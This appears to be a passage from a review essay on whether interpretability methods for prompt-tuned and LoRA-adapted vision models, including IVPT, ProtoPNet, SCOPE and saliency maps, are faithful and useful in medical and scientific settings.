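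IVPT still has free vectors, which are now the prototypes and start from random values. ProtoPNet ties each prototype to a real training patch, but IVPT does not. People have to name an IVPT prototype from the regions it selects, with the same risk of error as when naming SAE features.

Even if a prompt is named correctly and does come from the wing, its origin doesn't show what information it gives the model, for two reasons. First, as with Prompt-CAM's maps, the wing's patches may already contain information from elsewhere in the photograph. Second, the fused prompt passes through the small trained network, which can turn (0.91, 0.09) into (−3, 5) if that lowers the loss. An average of patch embeddings at least resembles a patch embedding, but the network's output doesn't have to.

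The scores measure where a prototype is active, not what effect it has, so they can't settle the matter. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above earlier prototype networks on four backbones, using simply trained models with no special design, so a high score doesn't require prototypes to have shaped the model's training. For IVPT, Wang and colleagues also evaluated the ten concepts in the second-to-last layer, whereas the class score is the average over four coarse regions after the last layer.

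IVPT would make a causal test fairly easy, since each prompt has a known source. One could build the wing prompt from a photograph of another species, keep everything else the same, and check whether the prediction moves towards that species. If it doesn't, the wing prompt isn't giving the model much information about wings. For the coarse regions, one can remove a region from the average and see exactly how the class scores change. But this doesn't remove the information that other regions have already picked up from it through attention. Removing that information requires editing the photograph, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for Prompt-CAM with the blackbird's red patch.

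### The case against prototypes

A broader dispute about prototypes also applies to IVPT. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network and people find the same patches similar. They found cases where patches were similar to the network but not to people, and cases where the reverse was true.

In one experiment, researchers took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head to a head prototype. To move the match elsewhere, they changed some of the colour values by at most 8 out of 255, too little for people to see. ProtoPNet then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before, and still predicted the right species. In a test on 200 images, this kind of attack succeeded for at least one of the five most active prototypes in 99.5%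 of images with one backbone and 93.0% with another.

That result requires an adversary, and image classifiers of all kinds are vulnerable to crafted noise. In the other experiment, the problem could arise from careless data collection alone. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen if photographs came from different sources, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. With a ResNet-18 backbone, it reached 80.2% accuracy on test images compressed in the same way but only 44.8% on the originals, so much of its accuracy evidently depended on compression artefacts. Its explanations still showed a bird's head next to a similar head, which would have led a reader to think the model was comparing feathers.

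This is the more serious objection for IVPT, because it doesn't depend on how ProtoPNet draws its regions. Even a perfectly placed region doesn't show which of its properties the model used.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) found that a prototype's activation often depends on parts of the image outside the region it highlights. *ProtoMask* (2025) attributes this to the depth of current networks, in which a single position can receive information from the entire image. In a vision transformer, attention allows this from the first layer on. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers have criticised how ProtoPNet visualises its prototypes and proposed better methods.

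Prototypes can also become redundant. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) argues that the classification loss outweighs mild penalties for similarity, so several prototypes end up on the same spot. IVPT's part-shaping loss includes such a penalty, but IVPT also has a better safeguard. It assigns each patch to only one prototype, so two prototypes in the same layer can't highlight the same patch.

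### How well the reply works

Defenders of prototypes can answer that the network uses them in its computation, so people can measure the prototypes' faults and remove them through training. Hoffmann and colleagues largely accept this. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and present their paper as a call for caution.

They tried two remedies. Training on images with adversarial noise cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 75.8% to 56.3%, a loss few users would accept. The compression problem could be reduced with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Randomly compressing training images of all species raised accuracy on the original test images from 44.8% to 76.3% and lowered it on compressed ones from 80.2% to 74.7%. The similarities also became less erratic, though the problem didn't disappear.

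Huang and colleagues provide the best support for the defence. They revised ProtoPNet's training and added two modules. One makes the deep layers keep the spatial layout of the shallow layers, and the other lets each prototype count only towards its own class. With a ResNet-34 backbone, consistency rose from 15.1% to 70.6% and accuracy from 79.2% to 84.0%, without part labels in training. Prototypes can therefore be better placed without reducing accuracy. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits a prototype that mixes two concepts into two, to match how users see them.

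The reply is convincing about where prototypes are located, but less so about which property of a region matters, because a remedy like random compression works only for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. An accurate region map wouldn't have revealed the compression artefacts, and Hoffmann and colleagues could test for them only because they had introduced them themselves.

The same gap limits what a birdwatcher can learn from IVPT. Apart from the background, it has at most 16 concepts per layer for 200 species, so most concepts have to represent a part that every bird has. Its explanation for a red-winged blackbird could show that the wing contributed most to the score, but so could its explanation for a species with a plain brown wing. The difference between the two wings is in the 768 numbers of the region's vector, so someone who wanted to find every species with a red wing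 patch would still have to look at the photographs.

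## Low-rank weight updates compared with prompts

IVPT makes prompts easier to interpret by building them from image regions. We can say something exact about a LoRA update without such a redesign, because its low-rank form already limits which inputs it responds to and what it can change. This makes the update easier to inspect and test than a learned prompt, but it's much less clear that people understand it any better, especially in vision models.

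### What the form of the update shows

Write a_1, …, a_r for the rows of A and b_1, …, b_r for the columns of B. Since ΔW = BA, the update changes the output for an input x by

ΔWx = (a_1 · x) b_1 + … + (a_r · x) b_r.

If x is orthogonal to every row of A, each product is zero and the output doesn't change. Otherwise the change is a mixture of B's columns, so it always lies in the space they span. Here is a rank-1 example with a = (1, −1, 0) and b = (2, 1):

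| Input x | a · x | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 5) | 2 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 3, 5) | −2 | (−4, −2) |
| (2, 2, 9) | 0 | (0, 0) |

This update responds only to the difference between the first two numbers and moves the output only along the direction (2, 1). To explain it, one would have to find out what that difference represents and how moving the output in that direction affects the rest of the network.

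In a vision transformer, the effect also depends on which matrix LoRA changes. A rank-1 update to the query matrix changes a head's attention score between tokens i and j by (a · x_i)(b · k_j)/√D_h, where b is the part of the update's output direction that belongs to that head. The update can therefore shift the class token's attention from the reeds to the beak in a bird photo. Prompts can't do this within the layer where they enter, because they scale down attention to all ordinary tokens by the same factor.

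These limits apply to one matrix at a time. Once an update in layer one changes a token, later layers receive different inputs, and a patch that was orthogonal to their rows of A may no longer be orthogonal to them. There are also many directions to interpret. With rank 4 on the query and value matrices, ViT-Base has 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 pairs of a and b, and one photograph produces 197 × 96 = 18,912 values of a · x.

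### Why the factors are not unique

Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible r by r matrix M, leaves the product BA unchanged because M and M⁻¹ cancel. The model therefore behaves exactly as before.

This matters when explaining an update one component at a time. If b_1 = (3, 0), a_1 = (1, 0), b_2 = (0, 1) and a_2 = (0, 1), then ΔW has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Replacing b_2 with b_2 + 10b_1 and a_1 with a_1 − 10a_2 leaves ΔW unchanged, but the second component now contributes entries of 30 and 1 instead of a single entry of 1. Deleting it therefore changes ΔW much more than it would have before the replacement. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that deleting one component can change ΔW by any amount from the smallest singular value of ΔW upwards.

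Some properties don't depend on the choice of factors. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that the spaces spanned by the two factors stay the same. *W2T* (2026) goes further and uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) as a standard form:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ.

The input directions v are at right angles to each other, as are the output directions u, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. If no two singular values are equal, the decomposition is unique apart from signs. This uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the directions mean anything. For example, if the directions for "long neck" and "grey wing" aren't at right angles, the SVD has to mix them. A second training run can also produce a different ΔW, just as it can produce different prompts.

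### Recovering hidden concepts from image generators

The strongest evidence that ΔW reveals what an adapter has learned comes from models that generate images from text. People share LoRA adapters for these models online, often to depict a particular person, and uploaders don't always disclose what an adapter does. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, tried to recover the concept from just the adapter and its base model. Their method, SCOPE, has three steps:

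1. Compute the SVD of ΔW wherever the update acts on the text, and keep the two input directions with the largest singular values.
2. Score words and phrases by how closely their internal vectors align with these directions, and combine the best into prompts. An evolutionary search then improves the prompts without generating any images.
3. Generate images from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter. Choose a prompt whose images are consistent, resemble those from the other prompts, and differ from what the base model produces.

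The full benchmark has 164 adapters for two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The main comparison covers Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters for real people, invented people and anime characters, all trained with a readable trigger word, such as the person's name. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the generated images and the average direction of the embeddings of reference images of the concept. Lower scores are better.

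| Method | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.114 |
| SCOPE with two random directions | 0.334 |
| SCOPE with the two weakest directions of the update | 0.398 |
| PEZ, which is given images of the concept | 0.183 |
| VisDiff, which compares images from the two models | 0.383 |

The random directions are the most useful control because the rest of the method stays the same. Their much worse score shows that the directions with the largest singular values point towards the concept.

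SCOPE partly recovers the trigger word, though. Its prompt for an adapter of Brad Pitt included "bradldpitt" and "braddepitt". Qiu and colleagues therefore trained pairs of adapters on the same images, one with a readable trigger and one with a meaningless string. The meaningless string raised the average discrepancy from 0.129 to 0.252. That is still below 0.3, their cutoff for counting a prompt as revealing the concept, but the average for invented people on SDXL was 0.358. A creator can therefore make a concept harder to find by choosing an obscure trigger. A more elaborate attack, which spread the update over more directions during training, hid the concept in only 4.0% of the adapters that could still generate it.

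CLIP helps choose the prompt and also scores the result, so a different image encoder would provide a more independent test. SCOPE also looks for one main concept, so it could miss an adapter's harmful side effect. Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

Applying the same idea to an image classifier would take some work. SCOPE can search a vocabulary because the layers it examines process text. For CLIP's image encoder, the search would have to be through photographs, for patches that align with the leading directions. A classifier also outputs class scores, not a picture in which someone could recognise the concept.

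### An explanation module for CLIP

*Attention Lattice Adapter* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) combines LoRA with an explanation module on CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder. The module produces a heat map from the features of several layers, and the classifier multiplies the encoder's final features by this map, position by position. Training uses only class labels, which in methods of this type can produce maps that cover just a few pixels. To prevent this, Hirano and colleagues freeze the module in every other epoch and replace the map with a matrix of ones.

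The main measure is the overlap between the map and the outline of the object, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, the overlap averaged 0.693 over five runs, compared with 0.161 for Grad-CAM, the best of the five older methods. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, a single run gave 0.379, compared with 0.218. Without LoRA, the overlap on CUB was only 0.477.

However, the heat map explains a prediction, not the LoRA weights that helped produce it. Overlap with the whole bird also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model recognises a blackbird by its red wing patch, a faithful map should highlight the patch and leave out most of the bird. When Hirano and colleagues removed the alternating epochs, overlap fell from 0.693 to 0.495, but the insertion score minus the deletion score hardly changed (0.702 without them, 0.697 with them). The alternating epochs therefore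 made the maps look much better without making them measurably more faithful. The published results don't include classification accuracy, so we don't know whether the module reduces it.

### Which concepts an update writes to

*Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to interpreting the update itself. It tests a training penalty on both CLIP's ViT-B/32 and a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The results below are for CLIP. The researchers used an SAE trained on the frozen model to pick 128 concepts that affect the new task and 128 others that are often active on its images. For each concept direction d, they measured the length of dᵀΔW, which shows how strongly the update can write along that direction. This length is the same however ΔW is factored.

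On a dataset of aircraft, ordinary LoRA updated task concepts and other concepts equally, with an average of 0.20 each. The penalty discourages updates outside the task concepts and keeps the other concepts' activations near their original values. With it, the averages were 0.26 for the task concepts and 0.11 for the others. The task concepts that received the largest updates included recognisable types such as military jets and airliners. Over ten tasks, the penalty also raised the adapted model's average accuracy on four unrelated datasets from 74.1% to 80.2%, close to the frozen model's 82.6%.

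How much a weight update writes along a concept's direction doesn't show how much the concept's activation changes, because the change also depends on the inputs and concept directions overlap. When Kowsar and colleagues restricted the whole update to the space of the task concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, an unrelated dataset, was 43.8%, compared with 53.1% for ordinary LoRA. An explanation based only on the weights would have suggested that the other concepts were unaffected.

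### Evidence from language models

The most direct attempt to interpret LoRA directions used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 update for every attention and feed-forward matrix on 1,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems. These updates recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. The factors of a rank-1 update are unique up to scale and sign, so each matrix has one well-defined value of a · x per token, as in the example above, for a total of 448 values per token.

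Another language model read the texts with the highest values and judged 22% of the directions to have one clear meaning, about the same as for the model's ordinary neurons. One direction responded to the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind. An SAE trained on all 448 values did better, with 62% of its features judged clear. So even in an update of the lowest possible rank, most directions mixed several meanings.

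These labels describe what activates a direction, but not what the direction does. Ward and colleagues tried to find out by amplifying directions, but the results were inconclusive, and they typically needed more than 50 times the normal values to see a noticeable effect. Removing components was more informative and showed that the feed-forward updates mattered far more than the attention updates.

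*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) raises the concern that existing tools could miss what LoRA adds. The study recorded how LoRA changed the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B, another language model, and passed these differences through SAEs trained on the unadapted model. The reconstruction error was always larger than the difference. New SAEs trained on the differences had 46% to 86% less error.

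This is weak evidence for the concern, because the original SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations, not differences between them. If LoRA lowers a familiar feature from 5 to 3, the difference is −2, and an SAE with nonnegative activations can't represent that as a decrease in the feature. For MaPLe, Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by passing each model's full activations through the SAE.

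Prasanth K also compares the directions of the new and old features. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.071. The paper compares this with the value of about zero expected for random directions, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would be about 0.067. The new features are therefore hardly closer to the old ones than chance, perhaps because LoRA adds something new, or because training barely moved many of them from their random starting values. The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the study can't connect the differences in features to behaviour.

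### Prompts and LoRA side by side

The table compares deep visual prompts with LoRA on the attention matrices of a vision transformer.

| | Learned prompts | LoRA update |
|---|---|---|
| What one can inspect | The attention each prompt receives and the change it makes in each head | ΔW, its input and output directions, and how strongly each token activates them |
| Where the change acts | On tokens, in proportion to their attention to the prompts | On every token that passes through an adapted matrix |
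| Effect on attention within a layer | Reduces attention to all ordinary tokens by the same factor | Can change which ordinary tokens receive more attention |
| How to remove it | Leave out the prompts | Subtract BA or reload the original weights |
| How to test a part of it | Remove one prompt or one layer's prompts | Remove one matrix's update or one SVD component |

Removal is exact in both cases, as long as the original model is available. *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025) describes merging the update into the weights of a vision transformer. After merging, recovering ΔW requires subtracting the original weights, and users can't simply switch the update off for unrelated questions, on which it lowered accuracy in the object-detection comparison.

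LoRA has an advantage for testing explanations because one can apply the update to some tokens and not others. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) does this when training models that process images and text, applying the update only to image tokens. Similarly, if an adapted classifier seems to depend on reeds, one could switch off the update for the reed patches alone and see whether the classifier still predicts "heron".

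No published study appears to have trained prompts and LoRA on the same vision backbone and compared how well people can explain the results. The concept studies by Lim et al. and Kamiya et al. covered MaPLe and CoOp, while Kowsar et al. tested LoRA and other adapters on a different version of CLIP. A fair comparison would require training both methods to similar accuracy, analysing them with the same SAE, and testing how well people can use each explanation to predict the model's response to edited photographs.

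## Whether explanations make adapted models more reliable or lead to discoveries

In their paper on IVPT, Wang and colleagues call interpretability "essential for enhancing AI reliability and enabling AI-driven knowledge discovery". These are separate claims that need different evidence. An explanation can make a model more reliable only if it is faithful to that model and somebody acts on it. It can lead to a discovery without being faithful, as long as it suggests a hypothesis that turns out to be true.

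### What the reliability argument requires

The reliability argument has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An adapted model relies on a misleading cue. To show this, one changes the cue in the image, or its feature inside the model, and measures how the prediction changes.
2. Accuracy on similar data doesn't reveal the problem. This takes a second test set in which the cue and the class no longer occur together, and a clear drop in accuracy on it.
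3. An explanation does reveal it. People who don't already know the cue should find it more often with the explanation than without.
4. Somebody corrects the model. The corrected model should do better on the second test set and about as well as before on the first.

Suppose a classifier labels a bird a heron whenever the picture contains reeds. Its test set has 500 herons, 480 of them among reeds, and 500 other birds, 10 of them among reeds. The classifier gets 480 herons and 490 other birds right, so its accuracy is 97%. At a zoo with concrete ponds and no reeds, it misses every heron. It also got all 20 herons without reeds wrong in the test set, but only someone who thought of sorting the pictures by reeds would have noticed, and an explanation is supposed to suggest that check.

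### Graffiti on freight cars

No published study seems to complete all four steps for a model adapted with prompts or LoRA. The closest is *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which looked for misleading cues in a vision transformer's predictions on ImageNet. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, so a model can learn to associate graffiti with the class.

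The researchers chose seven classes for which earlier work had reported such cues. For each class, they took one image containing the cue and traced the chains of internal features that led to the prediction. The three most important chains consistently included a feature for the cue. They then switched this feature off and counted the correction as successful if accuracy stayed the same and AUC improved. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The researchers report that the correction was effective.

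This is good evidence that a correction can work once someone has found the right feature. It is weaker evidence that explanations reveal unknown cues, because the researchers knew in advance that graffiti was the problem. Someone without that knowledge would have had to pick out the graffiti feature from all the others in the chain.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search that doesn't need this knowledge. When a model relies on a concept to recognize a class, the search checks how often the concept appears with that class in unbiased images. It labels the concept a misleading cue if they rarely appear together and a genuine cause if they often do. The paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. However, unbiased images are hard to obtain. If most of the freight cars photographed had graffiti, the search would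 count graffiti as a genuine cause. Rails would probably count as one in almost any set of images, even though a freight car can also be carried on a ship.

Wang and colleagues did look for faults in adapted models. One failure they found in IVPT was a "shark" concept that responded to the texture of water. They suggest removing such prototypes or improving the training data, but they didn't test either. When they trained IVPT separately on two photograph collections, it prioritised different concepts for the same classes, "dog" and "person". They conclude that IVPT suits settings where the data are expected to change, but each model may just have learned the peculiarities of its own collection. Testing each model on the other collection would help to settle this.

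A correction can also succeed without help from an explanation, as random compression did against ProtoPNet's dependence on JPEG artefacts.

### Prostate tissue

The medical studies of adapted models complete fewer of these steps. Wang and colleagues applied IVPT to Gleason-2019, a set of prostate tissue images graded by how aggressive the cancer is. They cut each slide into squares 256 pixels wide and had the model grade each square 3, 4 or 5.

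IVPT's maps for these squares highlight three kinds of region, which Wang and colleagues identify as glandular lumen (the open space inside a gland), diseased glandular vesicles and ordinary tissue. As the grade rises, the importance score for the vesicles increases, reaching about 0.6 at grade 5. The score for ordinary tissue falls, and the lumen's stays low.

Wang and colleagues say the maps are consistent with pathological standards, but they don't report that a pathologist checked them. Their study with 20 participants used only pictures of birds. They also don't report how accurate the explained predictions were on the prostate images.

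A pathologist might have questioned their view that the lumen's low score is reasonable because the lumen has no direct relevance to cancer. Gleason grading depends on how far the glands have lost their normal structure, and grade 5 tissue has few recognisable lumens left. A high score for the lumen would therefore have been just as easy to justify, so the match with medical knowledge is weak evidence for the explanation.

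### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

*XCoOp* (Bie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tried to give CoOp's learned vectors a medical meaning. For each disease, the researchers wrote a clinical prompt listing its visible signs. For melanoma, a skin cancer, these include an irregular pigment network and a blue-whitish veil. Medical experts had labelled such signs in two skin datasets, Derm7pt and SkinCon. For datasets without these labels, the researchers asked a language model such as GPT-4 for the most useful signs.

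XCoOp's training pulls the learned vectors for a disease towards its clinical prompt and away from the clinical prompts for other diseases. It does the same with the text encoder's outputs. XCoOp's AUC was 1.2 to 3.4 points higher than the second-best prompt method's on all four datasets. On SkinCon, the clinical prompts alone accounted for 1.6 of the 2.8 points gained.

The same experiments show why accuracy can be misleading. Without any additional training, CLIP classified 69.1% of Derm7pt images correctly, but its AUC was 50%, no better than chance. A model can get both scores by giving every image the most common diagnosis.

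Bie and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that XCoOp's prompts can be explained. The first is the average distance between the learned and clinical prompts, which was 1.10 for XCoOp, compared with 1.98 and 3.01 for two other methods. However, XCoOp's training directly rewarded closeness to the clinical prompts. Experiments by Khashabi and colleagues showed that a prompt can stay close to a text without doing what the text describes.

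To measure faithfulness, Bie and colleagues replaced the clinical concepts with random words, general descriptions or altered concepts, and performance on Derm7pt fell. They conclude that clinical knowledge faithfully explains the model's decisions. But XCoOp compares each image only with the learned prompts, so the clinical concepts can affect a diagnosis only through training. The experiment therefore shows that training with the correct concepts works better than training with the replacements, but not that the model used a blue-whitish veil in a particular photograph to make its diagnosis. Editing the veil out and running the model again would test that.

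Bie and colleagues also show heat maps of where images match the learned prompts, but report no evaluation by clinicians. The later *CoPA* (2025) turns clinical concepts into visual prompts for the image encoder and reports good results on three datasets.

### Drawings of clocks, cubes and trails

Mild cognitive impairment is an early stage of mental decline that often precedes Alzheimer's disease. *Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning of Vision Foundation Model with Adaptive Focal Loss* (Khoramdel, Hoseyni and Nikoofard, 2026) tried to detect it from three drawings per person: a clock, a copied cube and a line connecting a series of points. The data came from 918 older people at a Bangkok hospital, 267 of whom had the condition according to a standard cognitive test, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA).

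The backbone is a frozen DINOv2-Small, and each type of drawing has one learned prompt of 384 numbers. After the last layer, the prompt forms an attention query that selects patches from its drawing, and the attention weights serve as the heat map. Another attention step weights and combines the three drawings.

The full system found about 72% of the impaired people, and about 59% of those it flagged were impaired. At these average rates, it would find about 192 of the 267 impaired people in the whole dataset and wrongly flag about 130 of the 651 healthy ones. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best training checkpoint using the same held-out data they used for the final scores.

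The learned prompts made little difference to the results. The F1 score combines the share of impaired people the system found with the share of people it flagged who were impaired. In a simpler version of the system, the score was 0.617 with the prompts and 0.614 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation of about 0.05 between splits of the data.

Khoramdel and colleagues show the explanations for two people. For an impaired person whom the model classified correctly, the trail received the largest weight (0.40, where equal weights would be 0.33), and its heat map highlighted wrongly connected strokes. The researchers judged this clinically coherent, but acknowledge that they haven't compared the weights with the judgement of clinical experts. The labels are also not fully independent of the drawings, because the MoCA itself includes drawing a clock, copying a cube and connecting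 a trail.

The other person was healthy, but the model classified them as impaired. The clock had the largest weight, 0.41, and the heat map highlighted the top of its face, where the 12 was missing or oddly drawn. A missing 12 is a well-known sign of impairment, so this explanation is plausible even though the prediction is wrong.

None of these three studies measured whether clinicians made better decisions with the explanations. Testing this would require clinicians to diagnose comparable patients in three conditions: without the model, with its prediction alone, and with its prediction and explanation. The second condition is needed to separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the prediction.

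### Can people tell when a model is wrong?

A clinician who saw the highlighted clock might trust the wrong prediction more. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of effect in *HIVE*, a series of experiments in which nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations of image classifiers, including Grad-CAM heat maps and the matching patches that ProtoPNet displays. The explanations encouraged trust even when the predictions were wrong, and participants couldn't reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

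One reason to expect this is that a heat map always has a brightest region and ProtoPNet always finds a closest match, so a wrong prediction comes with an explanation that looks much like any other. The high ratings for IVPT don't contradict this result, because those participants judged whether the regions made sense and didn't have to spot mistakes. The *HIVE* participants weren't medical specialists, though, and a neurologist may be better at recognising when a heat map of a clock is irrelevant.

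### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

A heat map can't help find a fault in a model if it would look the same for a different model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once, progressively, or in only one layer at a time, and comparing the heat maps before and after.

For the function f = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (3, −1), which correctly shows that the output is more sensitive to the first input. If random weights turn the function into 0.2x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0.5), so the explanation changes with the model, as it should. A second test compares a model trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

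According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), these tests showed that two common methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are insensitive to what the model has learned. This can happen when a method mostly traces the edges in an image, which don't depend on the model's weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the data. The researchers built images containing two objects and trained separate models to recognise one or the other. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps differed from those for a random network. A method that fails the test on one dataset may therefore pass on another, which is a reason to repeat the test on the images one wants to explain.

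### From a heat map to a fact about the retina

Explanations might still lead to discoveries. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that scientists can combine explanations with causal reasoning to learn from models that outperform people. A discovery requires a model that has learned a regularity, an explanation that suggests what the regularity is, and new data that confirm it.

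Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues completed these steps in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), a study of photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from such photographs, though ophthalmologists can't.

| Stage | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing the model | 4,746 | AUC of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets |
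| Forming hypotheses from explanations | Examples and synthetic images | 14 hypotheses |
| First test of the hypotheses | 100 new images | 9 significant differences |
| Second test of those nine | 400 further images | 5 differences confirmed |

The researchers explained the model's predictions with Guided Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also altered photographs to maximize the model's "male" or "female" output. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became more prominent.

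Delavari and colleagues turned these observations into measurable hypotheses, such as that men have a larger optic disc, which passed the first test but failed the second. They confirmed five differences. Male retinas have a darker area around the optic disc, a greater total length of blood vessels, more vessel branches, more branching points, and more area covered by vessels in one quadrant. The last four all describe the same network of vessels, so they are probably not independent discoveries.

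The second test makes this study stronger than most. If none of the 14 differences existed, the first test would still find about 0.7 of them on average at the usual 5% threshold. The images in both tests were new, but they all came from the Vancouver hospital that also supplied some of the training images, so the differences might not hold for patients elsewhere.

The researchers started with VGG16, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained only the new classifier for two rounds and then trained all the weights, so the study didn't use parameter-efficient adaptation. A prompt-tuned model could in principle replace VGG16, because the later stages only require a model that finds the regularity.

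Delavari and colleagues treat explanations as a source of inspiration without assuming that they are accurate. This is sensible because the measurements on new photographs test a claim about retinas, and that claim can be true even if the model never used vessel length. Guided Grad-CAM's problems therefore matter less here than they would in an argument about reliability.

This also makes it harder to judge how much the explanations contributed. The vessels and the optic disc are among the most conspicuous structures in a retinal photograph, so a method that only traced edges would highlight them for any model. The researchers had trained a second model on shuffled labels as a baseline for accuracy. Comparing its heat maps with the real model's would have been Adebayo and colleagues' second test. Another useful control would be to ask ophthalmologists for 14 hypotheses without showing them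 any explanations, and count how many the new data confirm.

The five features also probably don't capture all the information a network can use. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), a model trained on 84,743 photographs reached an AUC of 0.93. On photographs from another clinic, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This suggests the fovea matters, yet Delavari and colleagues tested two hypotheses about the area around it, one on vessel coverage and one on the size of the vessel-free zone, and both failed their second test.

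They then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had guessed at chance level (51.6%) beforehand and did significantly better after about 15 minutes of training. The training included 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown, so they may have learned from the examples as well as the described features. This did not improve any clinical decision, since doctors already know a patient's sex, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the task as a proof of concept.

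A follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels. On photographs of 2,967 affected eyes, the heat maps highlighted the macula (the central part of the retina) in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men at higher risk of the form in which new vessels grow. These would be more useful findings, but they remain hypotheses. A highlighted macula shows at most that the macula helped the model predict "female", which may have nothing to do with disease.

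Studies often seem to stop at this stage. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*, a 2026 review, notes that several studies didn't check whether the highlighted regions contained clinically meaningful damage.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the ProtoPNet paper, argued against relying on post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that an explanation that always agreed with a model could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. She recommends models that people can read directly, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026), post hoc methods still dominate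 clinical AI.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed for adapted vision models. IVPT was slightly more accurate than ordinary prompt tuning, while Prompt-CAM was several points less accurate than a linear classifier on bird photographs. Rudin's first argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. Removing a prompt and measuring how the scores change is also post hoc, but it measures one effect exactly.

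Her alternative is also difficult to apply to a foundation model. A person can read every step of a scoring system with five medical variables. In IVPT, Prompt-CAM and the model for clock drawings, only the last steps are readable, and they operate on patch embeddings computed by a large frozen backbone. Khoramdel and colleagues say their heat maps directly reflect the information the model uses, because the attention weights are part of the computation. This is true of the weights, but the maps don't show what information the embeddings of the highlighted patches contain.

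### Testing and monitoring without explanations

Delavari and colleagues mention that critics of explanations in medicine have called explainable AI a "false hope". On this view, models should be tested on new patients and monitored in use, as drugs are. Doctors use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides, including two cases in which a convincing explanation misled doctors. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved this. In both cases, people understood the proposed mechanism,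 but only patient outcomes showed that it was wrong.

These examples show that an explanation can't replace a test. Explanations can still be useful, though, because a test only covers the situations that somebody included in it. A hospital could test a classifier on thousands of its own scans and not notice that it relies on a cue they all share. Testing at other hospitals would help only if the cue is absent there.

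Monitoring has a similar limit, since it requires knowing the right answer soon enough to act. The answer may be available within days for a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays, but if a model screens for early cognitive decline, it could take years to learn which of the people it classified as healthy went on to develop dementia.

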